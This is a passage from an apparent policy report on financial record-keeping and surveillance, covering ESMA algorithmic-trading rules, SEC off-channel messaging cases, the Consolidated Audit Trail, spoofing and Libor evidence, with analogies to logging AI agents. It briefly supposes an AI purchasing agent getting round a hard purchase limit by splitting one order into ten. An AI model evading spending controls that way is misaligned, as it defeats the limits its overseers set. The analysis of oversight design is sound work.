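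The briefing defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided the trader then carries out the trade without an algorithm. A router that only sends orders to a venue does not count either, but one that also splits large orders into smaller ones does.

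ESMA counts trading as algorithmic when a computer determines the price or quantity of an order, even if a trader approves each order before it goes out. Firms that require this approval therefore can't use it to argue that they don't trade algorithmically. The same argument is likely to come up for AI agents, whose owners could say that a person approved every purchase. Under ESMA's approach, the logging duty would still depend on what the software decided.

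Firms can also vary what they count as one strategy. Some treat activity across many markets as a single strategy, while others could claim to have thousands. Either approach makes it hard for a supervisor to connect bad behaviour with the strategy that caused it. ESMA says a strategy should pursue a defined objective, produce observable trading behaviour, and be distinguishable from the firm's other strategies. This helps, but leaves plenty of room for judgement. AI agents would be at least as hard to count. For example, a purchasing agent that starts five copies of itself to compare suppliers might be one agent or six.

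### Changes, suppliers and explanations

The briefing defines a *material change* as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision rules, a new market, different risk limits, a new data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tested. This is a problem for systems that learn continuously, because the firm may be unable to name a single day on which the algorithm changed.

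An investment firm that trades with a supplier's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. Its contract should therefore give it access to data, test documents and records, and it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must comply with RTS 6, and so must the first firm if it is an investment firm trading algorithmically.

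This rule would be hard to follow for a company that rents a language model over the internet. If the developer updates the model without notice, the company can't log or test the change. A rule like ESMA's would push companies to insist on fixed model versions and notice of updates. A big bank might get those terms, but a small company probably wouldn't, and a logging mandate that ignores this would make the small company answerable for records that only the developer can supply.

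On AI, the briefing builds on an existing duty in RTS 6, under which compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. Regulators should look for evidence of this in the self-assessment that firms carry out each year. (AI trading isn't currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so these financial rules matter more than they otherwise would.)

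The briefing doesn't define an adequate explanation or require a firm to record the reason for each trade. Northfield could perhaps satisfy its regulator by describing the data PICKER-07 receives, its goal, the limits on its orders and its test results, even if nobody could say why it bought those 500 shares at 10:15. Such a description would contain much less than a reasoning trace, and it would be easier to check.

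Much of the briefing is about controls that stop bad orders, which records don't do. It followed a joint review by ESMA and national regulators, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices varied and weren't always robust. One required control is a *hard block*, a limit on price, value or volume that the trader can't override. A hard block at $200,000 would have stopped the order for 2,000 laptops, but the purchasing agent could still get round it by placing ten orders for 200 laptops each. ESMA expects firms to close the equivalent gap in trading by checking the running total as well as each small order.

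### Fines for bad reports

Firms have made mistakes in hundreds of millions of transaction reports. In March 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million over 220.2 million reports, and UBS £27.6 million over 135.8 million. About 49 million of UBS's reports were for trades it didn't have to report. The errors began in 2007, under an earlier version of the rules, and continued for more than nine years.

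In a much smaller case, the FCA fined the broker Infinox £99,200 in January 2025 for failing to submit 46,053 reports. It was the regulator's first such fine under the version of MiFIR that the UK kept after leaving the EU.

The fines work out at about 16 pence per report for Goldman Sachs, 20 pence for UBS and £2.15 for Infinox. The FCA doesn't set fines per report, so the comparison is rough, but a large firm clearly can't expect its fine to grow in proportion to its errors. The length of the two earlier cases is perhaps more worrying. Goldman Sachs and UBS, two of the world's best-resourced banks, sent the regulator faulty data for most of a decade, which suggests that a regulator can receive many records without knowing whether they are right.

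With so many fields, some errors are almost inevitable. If all 65 fields apply, a firm gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 6% of its reports will contain at least one mistake. For a firm that files a million reports a day, that is more than 60,000 reports with mistakes.

### Reporting the same trade again and again

The EU has other reporting regimes besides MiFIR. EMIR covers derivatives, which are contracts such as options whose value depends on something else. SFTR covers securities lending and similar deals. Legislators wrote the three separately, so a firm may have to report the same derivative trade more than once, in different formats and through different channels.

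ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2026) put the industry's cost of running all three at between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year. The 18 national regulators and the EU bodies that took part in a parallel survey together spend about €19 million a year on the same reporting. Firms therefore spend at least 50 times as much on producing the data as these authorities spend on handling it, and, as with the CAT, those who choose the requirements pay very little of the cost.

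Under ESMA's remedy, "report once", a firm would send one report in a single modular format, and every authority entitled to the data would draw on it. ESMA estimates that this would cut annual costs by 22–24%, or between about €250 million and €1 billion. It expects the industry to recover the one-off cost of €0.9 billion to €3.6 billion in three to four years.

The €1 billion estimate is the top of a wide range and is based on thin evidence. The consultancy Deloitte collected cost figures from 30 volunteers, who had to guess what they would spend on a system that hasn't been designed yet. ESMA then scaled their answers up to the whole market in three ways. The highest estimate comes from the simplest method, which uses the raw survey answers without weighting and could mislead if big firms are over-represented. All three methods produce a saving, and the percentage hardly varies, so the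 prediction that the change would save money seems more reliable than the amount.

Even if legislators agree on the necessary changes by mid-2028, which ESMA calls optimistic, the new system would not start until the second half of 2031.

### Which fields were worth asking for?

In the meantime, ESMA wants national regulators to stop chasing errors in a short list of optional fields. Either the authorities don't use them or they can get the same information elsewhere. Four are in the transaction report:

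- whether a trade increased or decreased the size of a derivative contract
- the type of an option
- when its holder may exercise it
- whether the seller was selling short, that is, selling shares it didn't own

Three more fields are in RTS 23, which covers descriptions of the securities themselves, and two of those repeat the type and exercise style of an option. ESMA would also ignore three possible values in another field of the transaction report. Firms can leave their systems as they are, so the change relieves them from enforcement more than it shortens the forms.

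Under RTS 22, firms had to fill in a short-selling field by working out "on a best effort basis" whether a client was selling short. They had no reliable way to know, because a client may hold shares with another broker. Companies may be tempted to include similar fields in an agent's log. They can record which tool an agent called, but they would often have to guess whether the person on the other end of a message was a customer or a competitor.

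Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list, so regulators evidently still want to know which algorithm was behind a trade, or at least ESMA was not ready to let firms neglect reporting it.

Removing four of the 65 fields in the transaction report, plus part of a fifth, is a modest cut, and ESMA attributes the costs mainly to the structure of the system rather than to the volume of data. Frequent, uncoordinated rule changes are one main cause, and duplicate reporting is another. The third is that EMIR and SFTR require both parties to report the same deal, so firms must match their reports and follow up every discrepancy.

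That last cost is a concern for anyone who hopes to reconcile the logs of two companies' agents. ESMA declined to abolish two-sided reporting because regulators would lose the second, independent record. It would instead have the financial firm report for both sides when it deals with an ordinary company. Ordinary companies make up about 55% of those with reporting duties but account for less than 10% of reported trades. A rule for agents could similarly put most of the work on the larger party, though this would mean losing the smaller party's independent record.

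The type of field matters as well as the number of fields. Under EMIR, both parties to a derivative must report, as free text, the name of any index it is based on. Two firms can easily write the same name differently, so ESMA plans to be more lenient about mismatches in that field. Two agents' paragraphs of reasoning would be even harder to match, so nobody should expect to reconcile them automatically. The parts of an agent's log that must match another party's, such as the quantity, the price and the hand-over code, would need fixed formats, with free text alongside for a person to read.

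## What must firms keep of staff messages, and how is it enforced?

US rules require brokers to store staff messages and have people review some of them. The messages are nearly all free text, so a computer can't reconcile them the way it reconciles quantities and prices. When staff at many firms did business on apps their employers didn't record, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The SEC's current leadership regards that enforcement campaign as a mistake and plans to rewrite the rule it enforced.

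### Which messages must a broker keep?

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep every communication it sends or receives "relating to its business as such". The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, expressly includes messages between colleagues.

According to *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a guide from the law firm Sidley, the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, but the SEC has never defined it. The SEC came closest in a 2001 release, where it remarked that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it, whether it is on paper or electronic. Under that test, a firm must keep a broker's text about a customer's shares even if it was sent from a personal phone, but need not keep an email about lunch sent from a work account. A message that reads only "call me" is harder to classify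 because it could be about lunch or about an order that had just arrived.

The rule mostly doesn't cover phone calls. American brokers have no general duty to record calls about orders, so a broker's "sell today" usually leaves a record only if it is typed. MiFID II requires European firms to record such calls.

Brokers must keep messages for at least three years, and the messages must be easily accessible for the first two. A broker may therefore lawfully delete a message two years before the SEC's five-year limit for seeking civil penalties runs out. Some core records, such as ledgers, must be kept for six years.

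### Two ways to store a record

For 25 years, a broker that kept its records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022), then-chairman Gary Gensler supported the change as a way to update the rules for newer technology.

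The alternative lets people change a stored record if the system logs every change and deletion, along with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The system must also be able to recreate the original. Suppose an assistant records a customer's instruction to buy 500 shares, and somebody later tries to change the 500 to 50. With write-once storage, they could only add a second record with the new number. In the newer system, the record would show 50, but the log would show the old number, the time of the change and the name of whoever made it.

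This requirement applies only to final records, as Mondaq, a legal news site, points out. That makes sense for a letter, since few investigators need every draft, but it would make less sense for an AI agent. In the laptop case, an abandoned draft order for 200 laptops would show that the agent had the right number at first and went wrong later.

Whichever method a broker chooses, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. It must also have a backup or an equivalent, and be able to export records in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. An administrator with enough access might still tamper with the log of changes, though cryptography can reduce this risk.

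A more basic limit is that the completeness check covers only what reaches the system. If a broker texts a customer from a private phone, the firm's archive never receives the message, and no check on the archive will show that it is missing.

### Who reads the messages?

FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, lets each firm decide how much to review based on its risks, so firms don't have to read every message. The firm must record who reviewed a message, when, and what it did about any significant problem. Under FINRA's guidance to the rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

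Most firms start with software that searches messages for listed words and phrases. Some, such as "guaranteed return" or "delete this", point to possible misconduct. Others, such as "text my cell", suggest that a conversation is about to move to a channel the firm can't monitor. Keyword lists are cheap and easy to explain to an examiner, but they can't distinguish a threat from a joke, and staff can learn to avoid the words. Many firms therefore add machine-learning classifiers, which score a message by its wording and context. Firms also review random samples, partly to find out what the software misses.

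A reviewer closes most of the resulting alerts within a minute or two and escalates the rest to a compliance officer, who may read the surrounding messages, compare them with the employee's trades and question the employee.

False alarms take up most of this work. Suppose a firm's staff send 200,000 messages a day, of which 20 deserve attention. A filter that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 18 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the alerts would be false. At two minutes each, the alerts would take about 67 hours to read, a day's work for eight or nine people.

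Using the filter is still much better than sampling alone. If the same people read 2,000 messages picked at random, they would find one of the 20 bad ones about every five days. The firm could also make the filter stricter, so that it flags only 0.1% of harmless messages but catches half of the bad ones. This would cut the reading by about 90%, but the firm would miss ten bad messages a day instead of two. Anyone who wants people to review agents' reasoning traces would face the same choice, probably with far more text.

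### What JPMorgan's software never received

A filter can't flag data it never receives. In March 2024 two US banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million for failing to monitor trading properly on at least 30 venues worldwide. In May the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, added a $200 million penalty but credited the bank for half of it, bringing the total to about $448 million.

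The gap was in order and trade data, not staff messages, but its cause matters for any kind of surveillance. According to the CFTC, JPMorgan's systems missed billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, nearly all of them from one exchange. The bank had assumed that data received directly from an exchange must be complete, so it did not check. It found the gap itself in 2021, while connecting a new exchange. JPMorgan said its review of the missed data found no employee misconduct or harm to clients.

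The mistake could last for seven years because a missing feed, like honest trading, produces no alerts. Simply comparing the number of orders the exchange handled with the number the surveillance system received would probably have exposed it in the first week.

### The off-channel cases

An *off-channel communication* is a business message sent through an app or device the firm doesn't record. The usual channels were WhatsApp and texting on personal phones. Nearly every large firm had a policy against using them for business, but staff at all levels did so anyway, often because their customers used them.

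The SEC's campaign began in December 2021 with JPMorgan's securities business, which paid the agency $125 million. The firm admitted that for almost three years its staff had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had kept none of these messages. Managing directors and supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the firm's policy, did it too. During the same period, the firm received SEC subpoenas in several other investigations and frequently answered them without searching its employees' phones. It acknowledged that this had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and, in some instances, permanently prevented it.

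The SEC then turned to the rest of the industry. Its staff had firms collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees, and found business messages at firm after firm. In September 2022 it announced settlements with 16 firms for a combined $1.1 billion. The last big group of settlements came in January 2025, when 12 firms agreed to pay a combined total of more than $63 million.

By then the SEC had brought about 100 cases and collected more than $2 billion in fines, according to Choe and Patrone (2026), lawyers at the law firm Milbank. The fines averaged roughly $20 million per case but varied widely, and those in the final group ran from $600,000 to $12 million. The CFTC collected more than $1 billion in parallel cases.

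Hardly any of these cases accused a firm of cheating its customers. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the trade body SIFMA, cites two SEC commissioners who criticized the cases for mainly revealing violations of the retention rules themselves.

### Did hidden messaging fall?

Many of the settlements required firms to hire consultants to review how they kept messages from personal devices and how they dealt with staff who broke the policy. Firms issued work phones, installed software to archive texts and WhatsApp messages, and had staff regularly certify that they were following the rules. Some also penalised staff financially. In January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Morgan Stanley's penalties ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million per person.

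Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign boosted firms' efforts to comply. That seems right, but nobody appears to have published a measure of whether hidden messaging also fell.

It would be hard to measure whether firms' records of staff messages are now more complete. The number of cases is not a good measure, because the SEC stopped bringing them for reasons unrelated to how often bankers text. A rise in archived WhatsApp messages could mean that staff had moved their business chats to the recorded version, or that everyone was sending more messages. The best test would be to sample personal phones again, as the SEC's staff did, and compare the results with the earlier sample. Even that would miss people who had switched to phone calls or disappearing messages. The two agencies' penalties of more than $3 billion have therefore produced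 plenty of evidence that firms took the rule seriously, but very little about whether their records improved.

### Strict liability or a safe harbour?

The industry's main complaint is that the SEC applied *strict liability*, under which a firm breaks the rule whenever a business message goes missing, however hard it tried to prevent that. Suppose each of a bank's 10,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of sending a business text from a personal phone in a given month. About ten people will do so in a typical month, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000.

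SIFMA wants a *safe harbour*, under which a firm with reasonable policies and procedures would not be liable for such slips. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), a statement from the trade body for investment funds, makes the same request for investment advisers.

SIFMA's claim that the SEC gave no credit for good-faith efforts is slightly overstated. In September 2024 the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported itself, but imposed no penalty. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda still dissented. They noted that Qatalyst had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years, and they doubted that firms had any achievable way to comply.

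The SEC argues that investigations depend on records, and that a firm under investigation shouldn't benefit when they are missing. In a 2022 statement, Gensler called record-keeping vital to the SEC's work as "the cop on the beat". JPMorgan's admissions support the argument better than any general statement, because they describe actual investigations that lost evidence.

Missing messages also weaken the industry's argument that the cases showed no harm. ICI quotes the SEC's current leadership as saying that the cases "identified no direct investor harm", but a failure to find harm in messages proves little if the messages are gone. Some messages did survive on the phones that firms searched, and the SEC would presumably have brought more fraud cases if those messages had been full of fraud. The lack of such cases is therefore some evidence against harm, though weaker evidence than the industry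 suggests.

A safe harbour would be fair to a firm where ten people out of 10,000 slip up. But JPMorgan also had a policy, and its own supervisors ignored it. A workable safe harbour would have to depend on whether the firm looked for violations and acted on them, including those by senior people, and a regulator would need to check this.

A maximum error rate, like the one for reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail, would be hard to apply to messages. FINRA can calculate an error rate because it knows how many reports a broker filed, but nobody knows how many business texts the broker's staff sent from their own phones.

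### The SEC retreats, but a court does not

The SEC has brought no similar cases since January 2025, according to Choe and Patrone. Atkins, who became chairman that year, has repeatedly criticised the campaign. In a speech that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported, he called the use of Rule 17a-4 a "dragnet" that stretched the words "business as such" beyond common sense.

Despite this retreat, the SEC refused when some firms asked it to reopen their settlements because they had paid disproportionately high penalties. It cited its interest in keeping settlements final. One of the firms, Apex Clearing, took the matter to a federal appeals court.

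FINRA, which enforces its own rules as well as the SEC's, has not changed its focus as the SEC has (Sullivan, 2026). In January 2026 it fined the broker Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over off-channel messages.

The SEC also continued one contested case. It had accused several former representatives of the broker Arete Wealth Management of recommending shares in an oil and gas scheme that turned out to be a fraud, and of using text messages to hide what they were doing. The SEC charged Arete itself only with failing to keep the texts. Arete asked the court to dismiss that charge, arguing that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that the SEC had never explained the phrase. It quoted Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda in support.

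On 27 February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused. Choe and Patrone report that the judge readily classed the texts as broker business because they covered soliciting customers, investments, approvals and raising money. The judge also observed that for now "the rules say what they say", and rejected the argument that an industry-wide problem must be the rule's fault.

Two of the representatives must also face a charge of helping the firm break the record-keeping rule. They knew that Arete banned texting, and the judge inferred that they knew the firm wouldn't keep the messages. But the judge rejected the theory that hiding their conduct in texts was itself securities fraud.

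The ruling came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the SEC's allegations are true, and it doesn't bind judges elsewhere. But it does show that a firm can't rely on the SEC chairman's dislike of a rule as a defence. If the SEC's allegations are true, people moved to an unrecorded channel because they had something to hide, which is the situation the rule exists for.

### The new rule has not arrived

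In July 2026 the SEC published a list of planned rules that included changes to record-keeping for brokers and investment advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the broker proposal would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", and that the SEC planned to issue both proposals in October. ThinkAdvisor's *Advisors, Take Note* (2026) lists a proposal on how advisers hold client assets for the same month, and Shaw's *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (2026) reports that it was out by 2 October. As of early December, the SEC did not appear to have issued the record-keeping proposals. The listed dates are targets, so the delay may mean little.

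Sidley notes that the SEC has labelled both proposals "deregulatory", so the new rule will probably cover fewer messages. As an indication of how far it might narrow, SIFMA's proposal would require a broker to keep only messages sent to customers or potential customers about the broker's business. The table applies the present rule and SIFMA's proposal to invented messages.

| Message | Present rule | SIFMA's proposal |
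|---|---|---|
| Broker advises a customer to sell 500 shares | Keep | Keep |
| Trader asks a colleague to delay a customer's order until the trader has sold first | Keep | No duty to keep |
| Broker tells a customer "I am running late" | Unclear | No duty to keep |
| Customer answers "Sell all 500?" with a thumbs-up emoji | Keep | Unclear |
| Broker's AI agent tells a customer it has sold the shares | Probably keep | Apparently no duty to keep |

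The second row is the most worrying. Colleagues are often franker with each other than with customers, so internal messages can be valuable evidence of intent. SIFMA points out that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more than the minimum. But a firm that expects trouble has an obvious reason to keep only the minimum, and conversations are hard to supervise once they have been deleted.

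The emoji is a smaller problem, but it shows how difficult the drafting will be. In the table, the customer's entire instruction is a thumbs-up, yet SIFMA lists emojis among the messages that do nothing to protect investors.

SIFMA would also exclude "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools", arguing that these are not communications between people. That seems reasonable for a broker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. But the exclusion, read literally, would also cover an AI agent that talks to customers or places their orders, so a firm could keep fewer records by replacing a salesperson with software. Choe and Patrone, however, count agents' conversations with customers among the new kinds of records that firms have to think about.

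The current rule gives little guidance on any of this, and the SEC has withdrawn a 2023 proposal that might have expanded record-keeping for AI. Even if the new proposals appear soon, the SEC must take public comments and vote again before they become law. Until then, brokers must keep every message about their "business as such", including those on employees' own phones.

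## Do financial records help catch or deter misconduct?

Financial records have clearly helped investigators prove some kinds of misconduct, such as spoofing and interest-rate rigging. The evidence that records prevent misconduct is weaker. The main users of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) say it works but have given few numbers to show how well.

### Reconstructing the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some that had been worth $30 or more traded for a penny. Regulators' staff published a first report twelve days later (CFTC, 2010). That report, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), offered six working hypotheses and could not completely rule out a typing error or computer hacking. It criticized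 the collection of trading data as "neither standardized nor fully automated".

Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check this, the staff needed the *order book*, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. The CFTC needed the book for one product, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on a single exchange. It had a second-by-second analysis by early July.

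The SEC needed the order books for thousands of stocks that traded on many venues. Its staff first tried to combine the existing audit trails, but they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They then combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which took nearly five months and covered only an estimated 90% of the day's activity (SEC, 2012).

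The trading record was good enough to show that buy orders dried up in the futures market before they did in the share market. The final report traced the May 6 flash crash to a trader selling 75,000 futures contracts through an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when panic raised the volume.

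The gap between two months and five is decent evidence that a single, complete record speeds up reconstruction. But one contract is also much simpler than thousands of shares, which could explain some of the gap.

### GameStop, with better data

The SEC had part of the CAT by January 2021, when small investors helped drive up the price of GameStop, a video game retailer. Some hedge funds had sold the shares short, betting that the price would fall, and had to buy them back at a loss. The SEC's staff wanted to know how much of the buying came from these short sellers.

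The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on 18 October, about nine months after the event. The staff had better data than in 2010 but did not finish faster, though they were probably under less pressure and also had to explain the basics of the market to the public. The law firm Goodwin (2021) thought the report did little more than explain those basics, and called it a "secondhand retelling of events".

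CLS Blue Sky Blog's *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (2022) criticizes how the SEC staff identified heavy short sellers. The staff looked for accounts with large negative positions, then counted what those accounts bought between 19 January and 5 February. But they identified traders by the code each broker assigns to an account, so a fund that was short 100,000 shares at one broker and owned 100,000 at another would have looked like a heavy short seller, although it had no bet on the price.

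The data also began only on 24 December 2020. If a fund had sold 100,000 shares short in November and bought them back in January, the purchase would have looked like an ordinary buyer's. The CAT's customer identifier should fix the first problem, but the second affects any new record. A company that starts logging its AI purchasing agent in June won't have a log of the agent setting up a standing order in May.

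### Spoofing in the order records

Suppose a share's highest bid is $10.00 and its lowest offer is $10.02. A trader who wants 500 shares more cheaply might do this:

| Time | Event | In a record of trades? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:00.0 | Trader orders 500 shares at $9.99 | No |
| 10:15:00.2 | Trader offers 5,000 shares at each of $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05 | No |
| 10:15:00.9 | Other buyers see heavy selling and lower their bids, and somebody sells the trader 500 at $9.99 | Yes |
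| 10:15:01.0 | Trader cancels the offers of 15,000 shares | No |

Placing the false orders at several prices is called *layering*. A record of trades would show only that somebody bought 500 shares at a slightly favorable price. The SEC noted in 2012 that the blue sheets gave the date of most trades but not the time, which made them particularly unhelpful.

Order records show the 15,000 shares, but they don't prove misconduct, because cancelling an order is legal and honest market makers do it constantly. Investigators therefore look for a pattern across many orders. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial under a 2010 ban on spoofing. His programs placed a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other, according to the appeals court that upheld the verdict in 2017. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), about 36%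 of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times in 2011 and made about $1.4 million.

Those figures would be hard to explain innocently, but prosecutors also had testimony about Coscia's intent. The programmer who built the software said Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

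Coscia traded futures, which the CAT doesn't cover, so the order data came from the exchanges' own records. His case is good evidence for keeping order records, but not for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on combining them.

Misconduct can go unprosecuted for years even when the relevant orders are on record. Navinder Singh Sarao was arrested in 2015, almost five years after the 2010 flash crash, and later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Prosecutors said that on the day of the crash his program changed its large sell orders more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CME's chairman told senators in 2014 that the exchange kept a "complete and comprehensive audit trail", and Sarao appears to have rebuffed the exchange's warnings for several years, Bloomberg reported. The exchange therefore had a record of the orders and had noticed his trading before he was arrested.

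A consolidated trail should matter more when a trader spreads a scheme over several brokers, for example by placing the false offers through broker A and the real purchase through broker B. The SEC pointed out in 2012 that the older audit trails identified the broker but not the customer. That could hide a manipulator among a broker's other customers, or make several innocent customers look like one manipulator.

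Linking orders between firms was a fairly small problem for FINRA's old trail, which failed to match only about 0.5% of each day's events in the winter of 2011–12. Its larger faults were that it left out customers' identities, options and much of the activity on exchanges. The benefit of the CAT is therefore what it adds to a system that already worked fairly well for some purposes, which is much harder to measure than the benefit of having records at all.

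### What traders wrote to each other

Stored messages were central to the Libor cases. Libor was an interest rate based on a panel of banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs, and it set the payments on a vast number of loans and derivatives. Some traders stood to gain if the rate moved slightly, so they asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's figure to raise or lower it. A submission of 4.05% instead of 4.04% would look normal, and a record of the figures alone could not show who had asked for it.

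Traders' messages helped Britain's Financial Services Authority identify who had asked Barclays to adjust its submissions for Libor and its euro equivalent. When the regulator fined the bank £59.5 million in June 2012, it had found at least 257 such requests made between 2005 and 2009. It traced them to at least 14 Barclays traders and some at other banks.

These messages were unusually good evidence because they were part of the misconduct. The traders had to write clearly enough for a colleague to act on the request, and investigators could compare each request with the figure the bank submitted that day. Messages between AI agents could also be useful evidence because the second agent acts on what the first one writes.

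But the messages didn't expose the scheme. Banks had stored them for years when regulators began to investigate in 2008, after press reports that some banks' submissions looked too low. Storing the messages evidently didn't deter the people who wrote them, either.

The messages also did not settle who was guilty of a crime. In 2015, a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, of rigging Libor, but the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. In New York, a jury in 2018 acquitted three currency traders who had used a chat room known as "the Cartel". In both cases the chats showed who had written what, but the two sides disputed whether the writers had been dishonest or had broken the law.

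### Does surveillance deter insider trading?

*Insider trading* means trading on important information that the public doesn't have, such as news of a coming takeover. Most of it probably goes unpunished. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2021) describes a study that put the chance of detection and prosecution in the US at about 15%.

*Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013) compared 22 exchanges in 17 countries, month by month, from January 2003 to June 2011, to estimate whether closer surveillance reduces insider trading. It scored each exchange's surveillance by the number of types of manipulation its software looked for, and its trading rules by the number of specific provisions. The surveillance scores came from a confidential survey, because a trader who knew exactly what the software looked for could avoid detection.

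The researchers counted suspicious price movements from six days before a company announcement to two days after. They didn't count prosecutions because those depend on how hard the authorities try. A movement was suspicious if it was more than three standard deviations from the share's normal return and no other news explained it.

Exchanges with a surveillance score one standard deviation higher had 67% fewer suspected cases, relative to the average, but the profit per case was at least 26% higher. More detailed trading rules were associated with 23% fewer cases and at least 53% more profit per case.

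We would expect higher profits per case if insiders weigh risk against reward. Suppose an insider who is caught loses the profit and also pays a $1 million penalty. With a 15% chance of being caught, a trade is worthwhile on average if it would make more than about $176,000. If the chance doubles to 30%, the threshold rises to about $429,000. Insiders then give up the less profitable trades, so the average profit on the rest rises.

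These estimates imply that total insider profits fall with better surveillance but rise by about 18% with more detailed rules, because there are 23% fewer cases but 53% more profit per case. This is a rough calculation from separate regressions, but it suggests that the number of cases is a poor measure of harm.

The same pattern could also appear without any reduction in insider trading. An insider who splits a trade into smaller pieces to avoid an alert may also move the price too little for the researchers to notice. Some cases would then disappear from the count, and the average profit of the remaining cases would again be higher. The journal version, *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (2015), sensibly added "suspected" to the title.

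Exchanges with better surveillance may also differ in other ways that discourage insider trading, such as having richer investors or stricter courts. The researchers controlled for several of these differences. They also used the start of MiFID II's predecessor, MiFID, in November 2007 as a natural experiment, because the EU imposed it on many exchanges at once. The average monthly number of cases, scaled by the number of trades, changed as follows:

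| | Before | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges under MiFID | 2.62 | 1.46 | −1.16 | −44% |
| Other exchanges | 4.39 | 2.98 | −1.41 | −32% |

After controlling for other factors, Aitken and colleagues estimate that MiFID reduced cases by about 26% of the average. That may be right, but the raw figures don't clearly show a larger improvement under MiFID, because the MiFID exchanges improved more in percentage terms while the others improved more in absolute terms. The law also took effect just as a global financial crisis was starting.

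The study's funders included a Canadian regulator and a research centre with a commercial interest in surveillance, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The study measured how widely exchanges looked for misconduct, not how much data they kept. Its findings therefore support combining records with active surveillance, but provide little evidence about records that nobody reads.

### What the CAT's users and critics claim

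In its June 2026 letter to the SEC, FINRA wrote that the CAT had "undoubtedly" strengthened the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation. It gave the most detail about the customer identifier, which in some cases was the only apparent link in the audit trail between accounts that were involved in the same misconduct but held at different brokers. In others, the identifier saved investigators from sending many requests to firms, or showed that suspicious-looking trading was innocent.

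This is credible because the identifier was designed to do these things and FINRA uses it. But the letter doesn't say how many cases it helped with, how much time it saved or how many requests it avoided. The letter's precise figures are about other matters, such as trading volumes and the CAT's 2026 budget of about $147 million. FINRA also has an interest in the answer, since its subsidiary runs the system, although the letter states that it does not represent the subsidiary's views.

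The CAT's critics mostly object to its cost, governance and privacy risks, rather than arguing that it fails to catch people. The SEC's concept release also cites a lawsuit that challenges the SEC's authority to require it. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group that has pressed for savings, opposed dropping the customer identifier because this would remove the CAT's "core function". The group's opposition is perhaps better evidence of the CAT's usefulness than FINRA's praise, because its members help pay for the system.

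In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether regulators needed the CAT to do their job, and whether other sources would be enough. The CAT had been collecting data for nearly six years by then, long enough that the SEC might have been expected to know the answers itself.

### Benefits without a price

When the SEC adopted the CAT rule in 2012, it postponed analyzing the system's costs and benefits until the exchanges and FINRA had produced a detailed plan. It had earlier estimated that the CAT would cost about $4 billion to create, but that figure assumed that firms would report in real time. The 2012 rule was looser, and the SEC said that the estimate might no longer be valid.

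The costs are now fairly well known, at least for the central system. The exchanges and FINRA have lent it $915 million, in addition to what brokers have paid. There is no comparable figure for the benefits. As a rough comparison, the CAT's 2026 budget equals the profits from about 105 schemes the size of Coscia's. Stopping far fewer than that might still justify the cost, because manipulation also harms other investors and may discourage people from investing, but it might not, especially once brokers' own costs are included.

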